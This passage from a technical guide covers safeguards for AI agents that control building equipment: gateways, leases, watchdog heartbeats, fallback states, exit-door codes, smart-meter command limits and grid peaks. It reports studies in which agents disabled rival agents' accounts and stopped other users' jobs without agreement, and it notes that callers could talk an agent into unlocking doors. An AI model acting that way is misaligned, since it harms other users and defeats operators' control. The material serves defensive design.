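| 5 | Occupants complain of cold, and the comfort agent restores the setpoint | 13 °C | 23 °C | 80% | 23 °C |

Step 5 restores the starting conditions, and the energy agent again detects spare airflow. If each change takes 40 minutes to show its effect, the offices swing between 21 and 24 °C three times in an eight-hour day. Every command is within its permitted range and looks like a sensible response to the readings.

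A reservation would break the cycle only if it covered both the air-handling unit and the ten zone controllers, and then a tenant's request might have to wait until the slot ended. Better rules for the two agents would disrupt tenants less. At step 3 the dampers were already fully open, so a lower setpoint could not cool the offices. The gateway can refuse that command and pass the complaint to the energy agent.

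The energy agent also needs smaller steps and a range in which it does nothing. Suppose it changes the supply air by 1 °C at a time, waits for conditions in the offices to settle, warms the air only if airflow is below 85%, and cools it only if airflow is above 95%. Its first step, to 14 °C, raises airflow to 89%, which is between those limits, so it stops. The saving is smaller than at 16 °C, but it lasts and nobody complains.

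The simplest remedy is to let one controller or agent manage both temperatures. The University of Sydney has a similar rule for ordinary equipment. Controllers that exchange data, such as those for a chiller and its pump, must share a network chain or a direct wire so that a single control loop governs them. Where two agents have to remain, the gateway can suspend both agents' access to the equipment and alert the operator if a setpoint returns three times in a day to a value it recently left.

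The closest experiment to this situation took place on computers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which the AI company gave three copies of a model the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Over four hours, the agents repeatedly undid each other's work. With every model tested, the agents soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction, and many disabled their rivals' accounts. Each model was run 120 times. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

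These agents had administrator rights, which no agent at the illustrative site has, so its agents could not escalate a conflict in the same way. But the conflict began because nobody had told the agents that others were working on the same system, which could easily happen in a building. Each agent's instructions should include the other agents' names, their jobs and whom to contact about a conflict.

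### Studies of agent teams

Agents can also fail together when their instructions do not contradict each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, using five Claude models and about 30 runs for each arrangement. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

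Teams of agents built less safe programs than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two models. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result from one agent, or from a team on one task, is therefore weak evidence of how a team will do on another.

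The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix a harmful result when they found one. Across all models, a single agent outperformed a team by 24 points, but by only 4 after adjusting for whether agents tested the program, found the harmful result and tried to fix it. On the recommender, those behaviours explained little of the gap.

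Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. It worked better to appoint a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it, or to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. On the sepsis task, the lead improved on the ordinary team by 26 points, the specification by 15, and the two together by 32. On the recommender task, the lead alone made almost no difference, but the two together gained about 8 points, so a site should use both.

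The illustrative site has the same gap in responsibility when one agent runs the workshop's supply fan, another runs the fume extraction, and neither has to check whether people can still open the doors. A specification for the site would state the limits that apply to the whole building. A lead agent needs more care, because one that could change everything would undo the separation of permissions. A safer version could read every point and release other agents' commands, but issue none of its own. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a lead agent with permissions this limited.

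*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one coordinator for everyone with a separate agent for each user, using 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and up to five models from three developers. The separate agents did worse in all four settings. In one, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30% if they could exchange messages and 7% if they could not.

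Agents in larger teams were more passive. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents also interfered with other users' jobs, stopping or shrinking them without agreement about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so an operator who looked only at the total score could miss that some users were worse off.

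In one setting that Paliskara and colleagues tested, personal assistants placed group orders. One user's special request reached the agent placing the order in at least 94% of runs, but the agent had the request in view when ordering in only 47% to 67%. They then reran failed cases with a software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73% of reruns with the check and 46% without it. Letting only a lead agent place the order raised the rate only to 47%. In a building, a command gateway could similarly hold an agent's command until the agent has read any waiting messages about the equipment.

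Shared cooling resembles the shared computing budget. If each tenant had an agent and the chillers could not satisfy everyone on a hot afternoon, the agents might stall or take cooling from one another. This evidence favors a single agent that receives all the requests and divides the cooling by a written rule. However, in Köhle and colleagues' simulated factory, a group of equal agents that shared one production goal did as well as a single agent.

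None of these teams controlled a device, so their percentages cannot predict failure rates in a building. Local controllers would contain many of the errors, and on most days a building can meet both its comfort and energy targets, whereas the sepsis task made a conflict unavoidable. But checking results is harder in a building, because an agent that changes a supply-air temperature may have to wait half an hour to see the effect on the rooms. The programmers could test their work within minutes and still often failed to do so.

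## Returning devices to local control when an agent fails

An agent's last command to a device can stay in force after the agent stops, until something releases it. Fallback returns the device to local control or a safe state when the agent fails or someone removes it. Fallback has to work without the agent, and often without the network.

Some connected products have no fallback. On 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider, left owners of Eight Sleep's heated and cooled beds unable to adjust them. BNN Bloomberg (2025) quotes a user whose partner's side of the bed had set itself to 110 °F (43 °C) and would not turn down. The next day the company began releasing an "outage mode", in which the phone app connects to the bed over Bluetooth and can change the temperature, flatten the base or switch the bed off.

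Thermostats have worked better than the beds during outages. Resideo's app failed for more than four and a half hours in February 2026, but the company told customers that they could still operate their thermostats directly, according to Pingoru's *Resideo incident* (2026). During a shorter outage that month, ecobee told customers that their thermostats would keep to their schedules and continue any energy-saving event already in progress, according to the notice reproduced in IsDown's *Thermostat Runtime Reports Slowness* (2026). These thermostats run their own control loops and use the cloud for extra features, whereas the beds needed the cloud even to respond to the person using them.

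### Five failures and how to detect them

| Failure | What reaches the equipment | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops | Nothing new | Its regular signal stops |
| The network or cloud service fails | Nothing new, though the agent may still be running | The signal stops arriving, or the agent can't reach its model |
| Replies arrive late | Valid commands based on old readings | A time stamp on each command |
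| The agent runs but gives bad commands | Regular, well-formed commands | Separate software that checks the results |
| An operator removes the agent | Nothing, because the gateway refuses its commands | The operator's action starts the fallback |

A device cannot tell a crashed agent from a broken cable, but it returns to local control in either case. If the agent's program runs on site but its model runs in the cloud, the program can keep signalling that all is well even when it cannot reach the model. The program should therefore send this signal only if it has recently completed a decision.

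Late commands can do more damage than missing ones. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) traces the October outage to a late command. Several programs kept a database's network addresses up to date. Each checked that its plan for the addresses was newer than the current one, but only before it started work. One program ran unusually slowly and overwrote a newer plan that another had installed in the meantime. A clean-up routine then deleted the old plan, along with all the addresses. Engineers had to repair the damage because the automation could not.

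A gateway should therefore check a command's age when it writes the value. At the illustrative site, the gateway rejects any setpoint based on readings more than five minutes old.

Bad commands from a working agent are the hardest to detect. A writer for Fortune (2016) describes a Nest thermostat that turned up the heat in the night. The writer disconnected it from a garage-door opener, but the heat came on again a few nights later. The problem stopped only after the writer also disconnected a fitness tracker, which Nest had blamed. A check for lost connections would have found nothing wrong. AWS had a similar problem during an outage. Its support site could bypass an account system that failed to respond, but the system responded with invalid data, so the bypass did not start and legitimate users could not get in.

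CISA recommends setting thresholds for returning to non-AI control, such as when an AI system's outputs fall below performance or safety limits. At the illustrative site, ordinary software removes an agent's access if five offices stay outside 19 to 27 °C for half an hour, or if the gateway refuses ten of the agent's commands in an hour. This software has the same role as the monitor in a Simplex design.

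### Heartbeats and watchdog timers

A heartbeat is a regular signal showing that a controller or agent is still running. A watchdog timer is a countdown that each heartbeat restarts. In VOLTTRON, the Actuator Agent can send heartbeats to devices, by default every 60 seconds. With a watchdog timer in the device, the sequence is:

1. The Actuator Agent writes 1 to a heartbeat point on the device, then 0 a minute later, then 1 again.
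2. Each change restarts the device's countdown, here set to 180 seconds.
3. If three heartbeats in a row fail to arrive, the countdown reaches zero.
4. The device ignores the agent's values, resumes its own control and raises an alarm.

The values alternate because a point keeps the last value written to it. If the healthy signal were always 1, the point would still read 1 after a crash.

VOLTTRON only sends the heartbeat. Ideally, according to its documentation, the device detects when the heartbeat stops and resumes normal operation, but VOLTTRON cannot make it do this. A controller without a watchdog program stores the last 1 or 0 it received and keeps using the agent's setpoint. Before relying on a heartbeat, the team should disconnect the sender and see what the equipment does.

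The heartbeat also comes from the platform, not the program that makes the decisions. If an AI agent hangs while the Actuator Agent keeps running, the device still receives heartbeats. The gateway therefore needs a separate heartbeat from each AI agent.

The number of missed heartbeats allowed before a fallback is a compromise. If a single missed heartbeat triggered one, every brief network fault would do so, but waiting for ten would leave a failed agent's commands in force for ten minutes.

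### How a lease removes a dead agent's commands

A lease is permission to hold a value for a fixed time. Unless the agent renews it, the permission lapses and the gateway releases the value. Suppose the energy agent raises the supply-air setpoint of air-handling unit 1 on a mild Friday afternoon, and its leases last 15 minutes:

| Time | Event | Agent's value (level 13) | Schedule's value (level 15) | Setpoint in force |
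|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent writes 16 °C | 16 °C | 14 °C | 16 °C |
| 14:10 | The agent checks conditions and renews the lease | 16 °C | 14 °C | 16 °C |
| 14:12 | The agent crashes | 16 °C | 14 °C | 16 °C |
| 14:25 | The lease lapses and the gateway releases level 13 | – | 14 °C | 14 °C |

Without the lease, the setpoint would still be 16 °C on Monday. If Monday were hot, the schedule would write 14 °C in the morning as usual, but the failed agent's value would take priority over it. The offices would warm up while the BMS showed a working schedule and no fault.

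Leases for building control are older than language-model agents. In *BOSS* (2013), Dawson-Haggerty, Krioukov and colleagues described operating system services that let programs control a large building, and they tried them in a building of 140,000 square feet. The services group related commands into a "control transaction". A program submits the commands with a lifetime, a priority, instructions for what to do if one fails, and a method for undoing them. A separate transaction manager carries out the commands and undoes the program's changes when the lifetime ends, the program cancels, or an error requires it.

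*Building Operating Systems Services* (Dawson-Haggerty, 2014) describes a program that responds to an occupant's request for a blast of cool air. The program submits a transaction that closes the room's heating valve and raises the airflow setpoint to 750 cubic feet per minute. After two minutes the transaction lowers the setpoint to 600, and after ten minutes the transaction manager clears all the writes. The room returns to normal control even if the program crashes or loses its connection after submitting the transaction. If one of the writes fails, the manager reverts them all, so the room does not get extra air with the heating still on.

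The way to undo a command depends on the point. If the point has a priority array, the manager clears the program's entry, and it can safely repeat the clear if the first attempt may have failed. For a point without an array, the manager must record the old value and later write it back. This could erase a change an operator made in the meantime, so the gateway should write back only if the point still holds the agent's value.

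A revert can also fail if the transaction manager crashes or loses contact with the controllers, because nothing else can withdraw its commands. Dawson-Haggerty's team had this problem repeatedly with BACnet, whose writes had no expiry time, and he proposed adding one to the protocol so that controllers could drop old values themselves. Until controllers can do that, the manager should record each change on disk before making it, so that it can finish the clean-up after a restart. A watchdog in the controller handles the case where the manager never restarts.

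Some building software already offers expiring commands. Trane's *Override Object* describes an option to make an override on an output point expire after a set time. *Setting timed overrides* covers software that requires operators to choose a duration, though these overrides work only on BACnet value objects. A buyer should ask whether the controller or a central server runs the timer, because an override timed by the server may last too long if the server is down.

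Short leases limit how far conditions can drift after a failure, but they make accidental lapses more common. The agent should renew a lease only after checking that the value is still right, because if a background program renews leases automatically, a hung agent can hold its values forever. Leases also do not protect against an agent that keeps renewing a bad command. BOSS was meant to contain programs that crash or lose their data, and Dawson-Haggerty explicitly excluded malicious programs from its scope.

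### Removing an agent deliberately

An operator who switches off an agent has to stop its new commands first and then undo its old ones. If the operator undoes the old commands first, the agent may issue them again a second later.

VOLTTRON's *Global Override Specification* lets an operator lock devices against new commands and return their setpoints to default values. The lock can cover one air-handling unit or every device in a building, for a set time or indefinitely. VOLTTRON stores the lock, so it stays in place after the platform restarts. If the operator turns off the option to revert, the devices keep their old values, and an agent's mistake could remain in effect while the lock is on.

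In VOLTTRON, a crashed program's reservation on a device can block a replacement program from undoing its commands until the reserved time slot ends. This is because the Actuator Agent returns an error if a program tries to revert the values of a device that another program has reserved. The team should keep time slots short and give the operator a way to cancel reservations.

### Choosing the fallback state

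The team has to choose a fallback state for each point before the agent first writes to it.

| Fallback | Where it works | Main danger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | Short gaps and slow equipment | The value becomes outdated | An office stays at 23 °C during a two-minute network fault |
| Use a default | Points with one value that is acceptable all year | Nobody has checked the default | Supply air returns to 14 °C |
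| Resume the local sequence | Equipment with its own working control loop | The sequence needs data it can no longer get | An air-handling unit follows its own schedule |
| Stop | Equipment that does more harm running than stopped | Something else depends on it | A humidifier stops before it soaks a duct |

A site can use several of these fallbacks in turn. The controllers at the illustrative site hold the last value until the watchdog expires, then resume their local sequence. If a sensor the sequence needs has also failed, they use a default. Doors and robots have their own fallback states, which later sections cover.

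Turning a device off isn't always safe. A stopped machine can't crush or burn anyone, but many building systems protect people or property by running, such as the workshop's fume extraction or the heating in freezing weather. Even a pet feeder can do harm by doing nothing, as TechSpot's *Petlibro outage left some smart feeders offline and pets missing scheduled meals* (2026) illustrates.

A point's default can also be "off" by accident. If a schedule has always supplied a fan's value, nobody may have noticed that the default stored with the point is still "off". The team should check the default of every point an agent can write to, because a revert may cause that default to be used for the first time.

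The local sequence is usually the best choice, provided it can run with the connections that remain. BOSS requires a basic control loop that can run the building, even if inefficiently, whenever other programs release control. To check whether a loop can run with the remaining connections, Dawson-Haggerty suggests listing the data it needs and the parts of the network that data has to cross. A zone controller with its own thermometer can run without an internet connection, but an air-handling unit that gets the outdoor temperature from an internet weather service needs a roof sensor or a fixed substitute value to do so.

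### How long the server room can wait

A fallback must finish before the harm occurs. Suppose an operator lets an agent stop the server room's cooling unit for a short test, and the agent crashes before restarting it. The servers give off 20 kW of heat, or 20 kilojoules (kJ) a second. Warming the room and its contents by one kelvin (K), the same step as one degree Celsius, takes 4,000 kJ. The room therefore warms at:

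20 ÷ 4,000 = 0.005 K per second = 0.3 K per minute

The room starts at 27 °C, the highest temperature the gateway allows, and the servers shut down at 35 °C. At 0.3 K per minute, the room takes about 27 minutes to warm by those 8 K.

| Step | Duration | Time since the last heartbeat | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The watchdog waits for three missed heartbeats | 3 min | 3 min | 27.9 °C |
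| The local controller takes over | 1 min | 4 min | 28.2 °C |
| The cooling unit restarts | 5 min | 9 min | 29.7 °C |

The fallback takes 9 minutes and leaves almost 18 in reserve, which matters because the cooling unit may not restart. If the technician learns this only at the ninth minute and then needs 15 minutes to start the standby unit, cooling returns after 24 minutes, with less than three to spare. An alarm at the third minute would give the technician six more minutes.

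A 15-minute lease is reasonable for an office but too long for these servers, because without a watchdog the fallback could take 21 minutes. The servers would be safe if the cooling unit restarted, but if it did not, the technician would have no time to start the standby unit.

The warming rate is the least certain part of the calculation. At 0.5 K a minute, the cautious guess in earlier examples, the margin lasts only 16 minutes. The 9-minute fallback still works, but the standby unit comes too late. The 4,000 kJ/K figure assumes that racks, floor and walls absorb most of the heat. The air in a 200-cubic-metre room holds only about 240 kJ/K, so if only the air warmed, it would use up the 8 K margin in under two minutes. The real rate lies between these extremes and is probably fastest at first, before the walls begin to warm. The team should measure it at the server inlets during a short,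 supervised cooling stop.

### Handing control over and back

Suddenly returning a device to local control can disturb it. In one BOSS test, a program lowered a room's temperature setpoint and released it ten minutes later. The room was far from its normal setpoint, and the commercial controller that took over swung the airflow up and down several times before the airflow settled. Dawson-Haggerty's remedy was a revert sequence that released control gradually. The sequence didn't need to communicate with the program, so it worked even after the program crashed.

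At the illustrative site, an office that an agent has cooled to 21 °C could return to 23 °C in steps of half a degree every five minutes. Controllers can also avoid a jump by tracking the actual damper position while the agent is in charge and starting from that position when they take over. A gradual release is wrong where delay is dangerous, so the server room's cooling should restart as soon as the equipment permits.

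Returning many devices to local control at once can also make electricity demand jump. If all 120 zone controllers leave an energy-saving mode in the same second, their dampers open together and the fans speed up. VOLTTRON's override can stagger its reverts. Releasing one zone every five seconds, starting with the most urgent rooms, would spread the change over ten minutes.

Returning control to the agents needs the same care. AWS used leases to manage its physical servers, and many of the leases lapsed during the database failure. When the database recovered, the management system had so many leases to renew that its attempts timed out before it could finish. Each failure added another attempt to the queue, and the system stopped making progress. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system, and took about three hours to restore all the leases. A gateway for three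 agents is far smaller, but an operator with hundreds of buildings could have the same problem if every site reconnected to one cloud service at once. A random delay before each site reconnects would help.

An agent should not regain control after a single successful heartbeat signal. When AWS's servers began to return, automatic health checks alternated between passing and failing because parts of the network were not ready. Working equipment was repeatedly removed from service and restored, which added to the load, until engineers turned off the automatic removals. In a building, an agent on an unreliable connection could similarly keep gaining and losing control of the same damper.

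The illustrative site requires 30 minutes of uninterrupted heartbeats before an agent may write again. The agent must first discard its old plan, read the present values and request new leases. The gateway rejects commands issued under the earlier leases, in case one arrives late. After a third fallback in a day, or any fallback caused by bad commands, the agent cannot write again until an operator readmits it.

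### Keeping the local logic ready

The better the agent works, the less often anyone uses the local logic. After two years, the local schedule may still heat a floor for a tenant who has left, and the only technician who understood the old sequence may have retired. CISA warns that people who depend on AI can lose the skills to run equipment manually. It also advises operators to have incident plans that include ways to bypass or replace the AI system.

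Local logic can also fail. In September 2026, ecobee found a bug that made some thermostats report temperatures that were too high if they had restarted since 23 August. A fix began to reach them a week later, according to IsDown (2026). A heating controller with that fault would leave a room too cold, with or without an agent.

Whoever changes a tenant's hours, a sensor or an agent's role should therefore update the local schedule at the same time. Staff also need to practice the recovery. AWS had no established procedure for recovering its stalled lease system, and has since said it will add tests of that recovery. A later section describes fallback drills for buildings.

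### A local model or fixed logic?

A site could run a smaller AI model on its own computer and switch to it when the cloud service fails. The system could then still handle occupants' requests, and a provider could not change the local model without notice. CISA notes that some modern controllers already run small predictive models, for example to detect anomalies or maintain a known safe state. These models are much simpler than a language model that chooses commands.

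A local language model works without the internet, but it can still hang, respond late or choose the wrong action. It also depends on the site's power supply and may use the same faulty sensor that gave the cloud agent bad data. Neubauer and colleagues call for research on systems that combine language models with conventional control and guarantee a maximum response time. Fixed logic already has a guaranteed maximum, and it gives the same output for the same inputs, so a technician can test it in advance. It cannot interpret a complaint that a room is stuffy, but people can manage without that for a day.

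An outage also wastes little energy. If an agent cut a building's energy use by 10%, a one-day outage would raise the year's energy use by about 0.03%. Avoiding that increase hardly justifies a second AI system that the team must maintain and test.

A local model makes more sense where the connection fails often or the operator doesn't want to send site data to a provider. It then replaces the cloud agent in everyday operation, using the same gateway, heartbeats and leases, and it needs the same fixed logic as a fallback.

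## Setting rules for doors, meters and electrical loads

A door needs two fallback states, unlike an air-handling unit, which needs one. When the power or network fails, the door should still keep strangers out, and it must let the people inside leave.

### Locks that open and locks that stay shut

A fail-safe lock unlocks when it loses power. The usual example is an electromagnetic lock, a magnet on the frame that grips a steel plate on the door for as long as current flows. A fail-secure lock stays locked without power, but many lock only from the outside, and people can still get out because the inside handle draws back the latch mechanically.

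Campus Safety's *The Lowdown on Codes for Electrified Locks in Healthcare Facilities* notes that an electric strike (a powered catch in the frame) on a fire door has to be fail-secure, because the door has to stay latched to hold back flames and smoke.

Fail-safe locks weaken security because anyone who can cut the power can open them. At the illustrative site, that includes anyone who can open the disconnect switch in the supply meter. Backup batteries prevent this, but a magnetic lock with a battery stays locked during a power cut, so people leaving need a way to cut the lock's power at the door.

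### What building codes require of exits

Most US states and cities base their building codes on the International Building Code (IBC), a model code with a new edition every three years. The 2024 edition sets different rules for electrically locked exits depending on how the locks release.

In the simplest arrangement, the handle or panic bar contains a switch that releases the lock. iDigHardware's *Decoded fire protection system requirements for special locking arrangements* (2026) explains that such a door must also unlock when the locking system loses power. The code doesn't require a fire alarm for this type of lock, or require the lock to respond to one, because people release the lock themselves as they push the door.

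Other doors unlock when a sensor detects someone approaching. A sensor can miss a person, so the code requires backups. According to Campus Safety, the door must unlock on loss of power, on a signal from the fire alarm or sprinklers if the building has them, and when someone presses a marked button within five feet of the door. The button must keep the door unlocked for 30 seconds, independently of the access control system. The International Code Council, which publishes the IBC, says the button must interrupt the lock's power directly, in case the control system has failed. iDigHardware's *Whats next 2024 IBC changes electrified hardware* (2022) reported that the 2024 edition also stopped allowing sensor-released magnetic locks on doors that require panic hardware.

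Some exits may make people wait 15 or 30 seconds, for example to deter theft, but a fire alarm or power failure must release these locks at once, according to iDigHardware (2023). New York City's code, hosted by American Legal Publishing, likewise requires sensor-released exit doors to unlock if either the sensor or the lock loses power. Places adopt new code editions at different times, so the facilities team needs the edition in force locally.

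In all these arrangements, a person can get out without help from the access control software. An AI agent must not change that, because the agent may hang or a fire may burn through the network cable before anyone reaches the door. No agent at the illustrative site can write to an exit button, an exit sensor, a delay time or the link from the fire alarm. To check that people can get out without the software, the team shuts down the access control server, unplugs the network and walks out through every exit.

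A fire department guideline from the City of Austin, Texas, has a useful format for the records. For each door, the applicant lists the type of lock, what it does on a fire alarm, on sprinkler activation and on loss of power, and where any override is. The illustrative site adds a column for the commands an agent may give.

### Which door commands an agent may give

Suppose the site adds a reception agent that answers the intercom and reads the visitor list. The table shows its command classes.

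| Command | Worst credible result | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock the main entrance for ten seconds for a verified visitor, in office hours | A stranger enters while staff are present | Act and report |
| The same command at night | Theft, with nobody there to notice | Ask first |
| Remove a departed employee's access | The wrong person can't get in | Act and report |
| Give someone new access rights | A stranger can enter repeatedly | Ask first |
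| Start or end a lockdown | People are shut outside with an attacker | No access |
| Change how an exit releases | People are trapped in a fire | No access |

The safety of a temporary unlock depends on how well the visitor is checked. A caller with a convincing story may get a language model to unlock the door, so the agent should not decide whether a visitor is genuine. At this site, the host's invitation creates a one-time code, which the visitor enters at the door. The access control system checks the code, and if it matches, the agent can request the unlock. The door's own controller times the ten-second unlock, so the door locks again even if the agent crashes.

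Lockdown is harder to classify. The agent may raise the alarm and show a security officer the relevant camera, but the officer gives the command. Locking the entrances can shut people out beside the attacker, and no safety function prevents that harm. Someone could also trigger a lockdown with a planted message. These risks justify waiting for the officer, although seconds matter in an attack, an agent watching the cameras might react sooner, and a false lockdown seems easy to reverse. Even the officer's lockdown blocks only entry, because the exits release as usual.

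A change to access rights lasts longer than an unlock, and mistakes are harder to notice because people rarely report having too much access. Removing rights is usually less dangerous than granting them, since the person can still leave the building and will soon report the problem. However, the agent has to ask before it removes access from someone the site needs in an emergency, such as the technician who starts the standby cooling unit.

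### When staff cannot get in

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 showed why repair staff need a way into buildings that does not depend on the network. According to the company's engineering account, published the next day, a maintenance command accidentally disconnected its data centres from one another. A bug in the audit software kept it from stopping the command. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres and acknowledged that the sites' physical security slowed them down.

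The New York Times reported that some Facebook employees could not enter buildings or conference rooms because their badges had stopped working. Facebook's account does not mention badges, so this detail depends on what employees told reporters. No AI agent was involved, but an agent could send the same kind of command.

At the illustrative site, each door controller keeps its own copy of the badge list, so badges work when the server is down. The copy may be out of date, so a person dismissed that morning might still get in. The team accepts this risk for offices. It also keeps mechanical keys for the plant room and server room in a safe that the duty technician can open without a badge.

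### Reading, pricing, limiting and disconnecting

Commands to electricity meters range from harmless to among the most dangerous on the site.

| Meter command | What a mistake can do | Class at the illustrative site |
|---|---|---|
| Read consumption | Reveal when a tenant's staff are in | Act alone, for the site's own submeters |
| Change a tariff | Produce wrong bills, or make equipment run at the wrong hours | Ask first |
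| Limit or pause a load | Leave a car uncharged; many loads together can disturb the grid | Act and report, within a power limit |
| Disconnect the supply | Stop lifts, servers, ventilation and medical devices | No access |

A tariff change can lead to a loss of supply. If a supplier switches a customer to prepayment, the electricity may stop when the credit runs out. Prepayment was the main purpose of the remote switch in smart meters in 2010, when Anderson and Fuloria warned about the switch in *Who Controls the off Switch?* Utilities also wanted the switch for customers who accept interruptions in return for a lower price, and for rolling power cuts during shortages.

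Anderson and Fuloria argued that the remote switch created a security problem on a scale energy companies had never faced, because utilities were about to install hundreds of millions of meters with one. Previously, utilities usually had to send someone to a home to cut off its power. With remote switches, one stolen key or faulty program could cut off a city. If a million homes each draw 1 kW, disconnecting them all at once removes 1,000 MW of demand, and power stations must cut their output just as fast to keep the grid stable. Reconnecting them all at once would cause an equally sudden rise in demand.

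Disconnection is also the command with the least local protection. A zone controller can reject a bad setpoint, and a robot can stop for an obstacle, but a disconnected home has no electricity without a battery or generator.

### How Great Britain limits meter commands

In Great Britain, energy suppliers reach most smart meters through a central company, the Data Communications Company (DCC). Critical commands, which include disconnection, need the supplier's digital signature. The supplier sends a request, the DCC converts it into a draft command, and the supplier checks and signs the draft. The Smart Energy Code Company, which administers the system's rules, calls the result a "signed pre-command". An intruder at the DCC could not produce one without the supplier's key.

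A signature does not help if the intruder has the key, or if the supplier's own software signs thousands of wrong commands. The system therefore also limits how many commands a supplier can send. Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures*, now in version 5.0, sets out the process:

1. The supplier files a signed list of limits. For each type of command it gives a warning number, a quarantine number and a period, which can be anything from one minute to 30 days.
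2. The DCC compares the numbers with its guidance. If they look wrong, it telephones a senior officer at the supplier.
3. Any critical command for second-generation meters that is missing from the list gets a limit of zero per day.
4. If the supplier exceeds the warning number, the DCC notifies it. If it exceeds the quarantine number, the DCC holds the commands in its own systems, and they do not reach the meters.
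5. The supplier investigates and returns a signed file that marks each held command "release" or "delete". The DCC acts on the file within 24 hours.

The DCC also sets its own limits. According to Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection*, these can cover the total from all suppliers and the data values inside messages, so the system can detect an implausible number in a single message.

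Volume limits restrict the scale of an attack but do not protect each home. If a supplier's limit were 500 disconnections a day, an intruder could disconnect 500 homes before the quarantine began. A tight limit can also slow repairs after an attack, when the supplier may need to send far more commands than usual. Smart Energy Code Company's *MP265 modification report* proposes temporary changes to the limits to allow this. NCSC's *CPA Security Characteristic* (2026) notes that suppliers can choose to reach business sites' meters without the DCC, so these sites may fall outside the system. The operator of an office building should ask its supplier which route the commands take.

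A command gateway can use the same default of zero, so that an agent cannot issue serious commands until someone sets an allowance. Copying the quarantine needs more care, because a held command can become outdated. A supplier has five days to deal with one, and by then a customer due for disconnection may have paid. A setpoint becomes outdated within minutes, so the gateway at the illustrative site discards excess commands, and the agent must take new readings before it tries again.

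An energy supplier might want an agent to handle unpaid accounts. The agent could gather the records and propose a list, but a person should check each case, including whether anyone in the home depends on medical equipment. The agent should have no way to use the signing key.

### Many agents and one price

An agent can disturb the grid even while obeying every rule for its own building. Suppose 1,000 buildings each have an energy agent that can switch on 200 kW of car charging and cooling, and all of them do so when the price falls at midnight. Demand on the grid immediately jumps by 200 MW. If each building instead waits for a random time of up to ten minutes, demand rises by an average of 20 MW a minute, and generators have time to increase their output.

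The random delay slows the rise in demand but doesn't reduce its final size. After ten minutes, all 1,000 buildings are drawing power, and local cables and transformers have to carry the combined load.

*Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks* (Hein, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) simulated this local problem on a German rural network where one transformer supplies 99 homes and small businesses. In the winter case below, 30% of the connections had an electric car, 30% a heat pump and 30% solar panels.

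| How the devices chose their times | Peak load, as a share of the transformer's rating |
|---|---|
| No cars or heat pumps | 38% |
| Cars started at 18:00 or on arrival | 138% |
| Each car started at its own random time, mostly in the early evening | 79% |
| Each device minimised its own cost | 253% |
| One program minimised the peak for everyone | 38% |

When each device minimised its own cost, the devices together loaded the transformer to more than three times the level that random start times produced, and the voltage at the end of the longest line fell below the permitted range. Adding a grid fee that varied by time of day mostly moved the peak into the hours with the lower fee.

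A ten-minute delay would hardly have helped. A car that has used 9 kWh, the average commute in the simulation, needs about 52 minutes on an 11 kW charger. If all the cars start within ten minutes of one another, they all still charge at the same time for about 42 minutes. The random times in the simulation worked better because they were spread over hours.

*An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new* (2026) gives a simple formula for when a new peak appears if prices are fixed in advance:

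new peak = *B* + *X* × *p*

Here *B* is the load in the cheapest hour excluding the batteries, *X* is the number of batteries, and *p* is the charging power of each. Suppose a street's old peak is 150 kW, its other load in the cheapest hour is 50 kW, and each battery charges at 5 kW. If twenty batteries charge in that hour, the load reaches the old peak, and any more create a higher peak.

### Does the market solve the problem?

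If millions of electric cars charge in the cheapest hour, electricity in that hour becomes more expensive, and some of the cars should charge at another time. Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, found that 34 of 38 earlier simulations had left out this price change. In a model of 100 German households, half of them with a car whose charging was optimised for price, the local peak load rose by 260% with fixed prices and by only 5% when prices responded to the charging. Both figures allow for the cars' extra consumption.

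This is a strong objection to the most alarming results, including those of Hein and colleagues, who used fixed prices and deliberately large, identical heat pumps. But Hirth's result depends on electricity retailers correctly predicting how their customers' cars will respond, and Hirth mentions anecdotal evidence that they don't yet do so. Hirth's simulations also show that a national price doesn't prevent new peaks in a neighbourhood with far more electric cars than the rest of the country, so a network operator planning for such a neighbourhood should not rely on the 5%.

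All three studies model conventional optimisers, so they do not measure what language-model agents would do. *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (2026) reports that in most home energy systems the language model only advises or passes on requests, and an optimiser makes the schedule. Those systems would synchronise as the simulated ones do. Language models that set the schedule themselves might choose more varied times, or they might all pick the same round hour.

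Agents can also act at the same time because they follow the same advice. Some large electricity users pay according to how much they use in the hour when demand on the whole system peaks, and they buy forecasts of when that hour will be. *Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets* (2026) warns that these users could act together if many of them rely on the same forecasts. One vendor's agent could have the same effect if it runs in hundreds of buildings and uses the same forecast in each.

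### Rules on random delay

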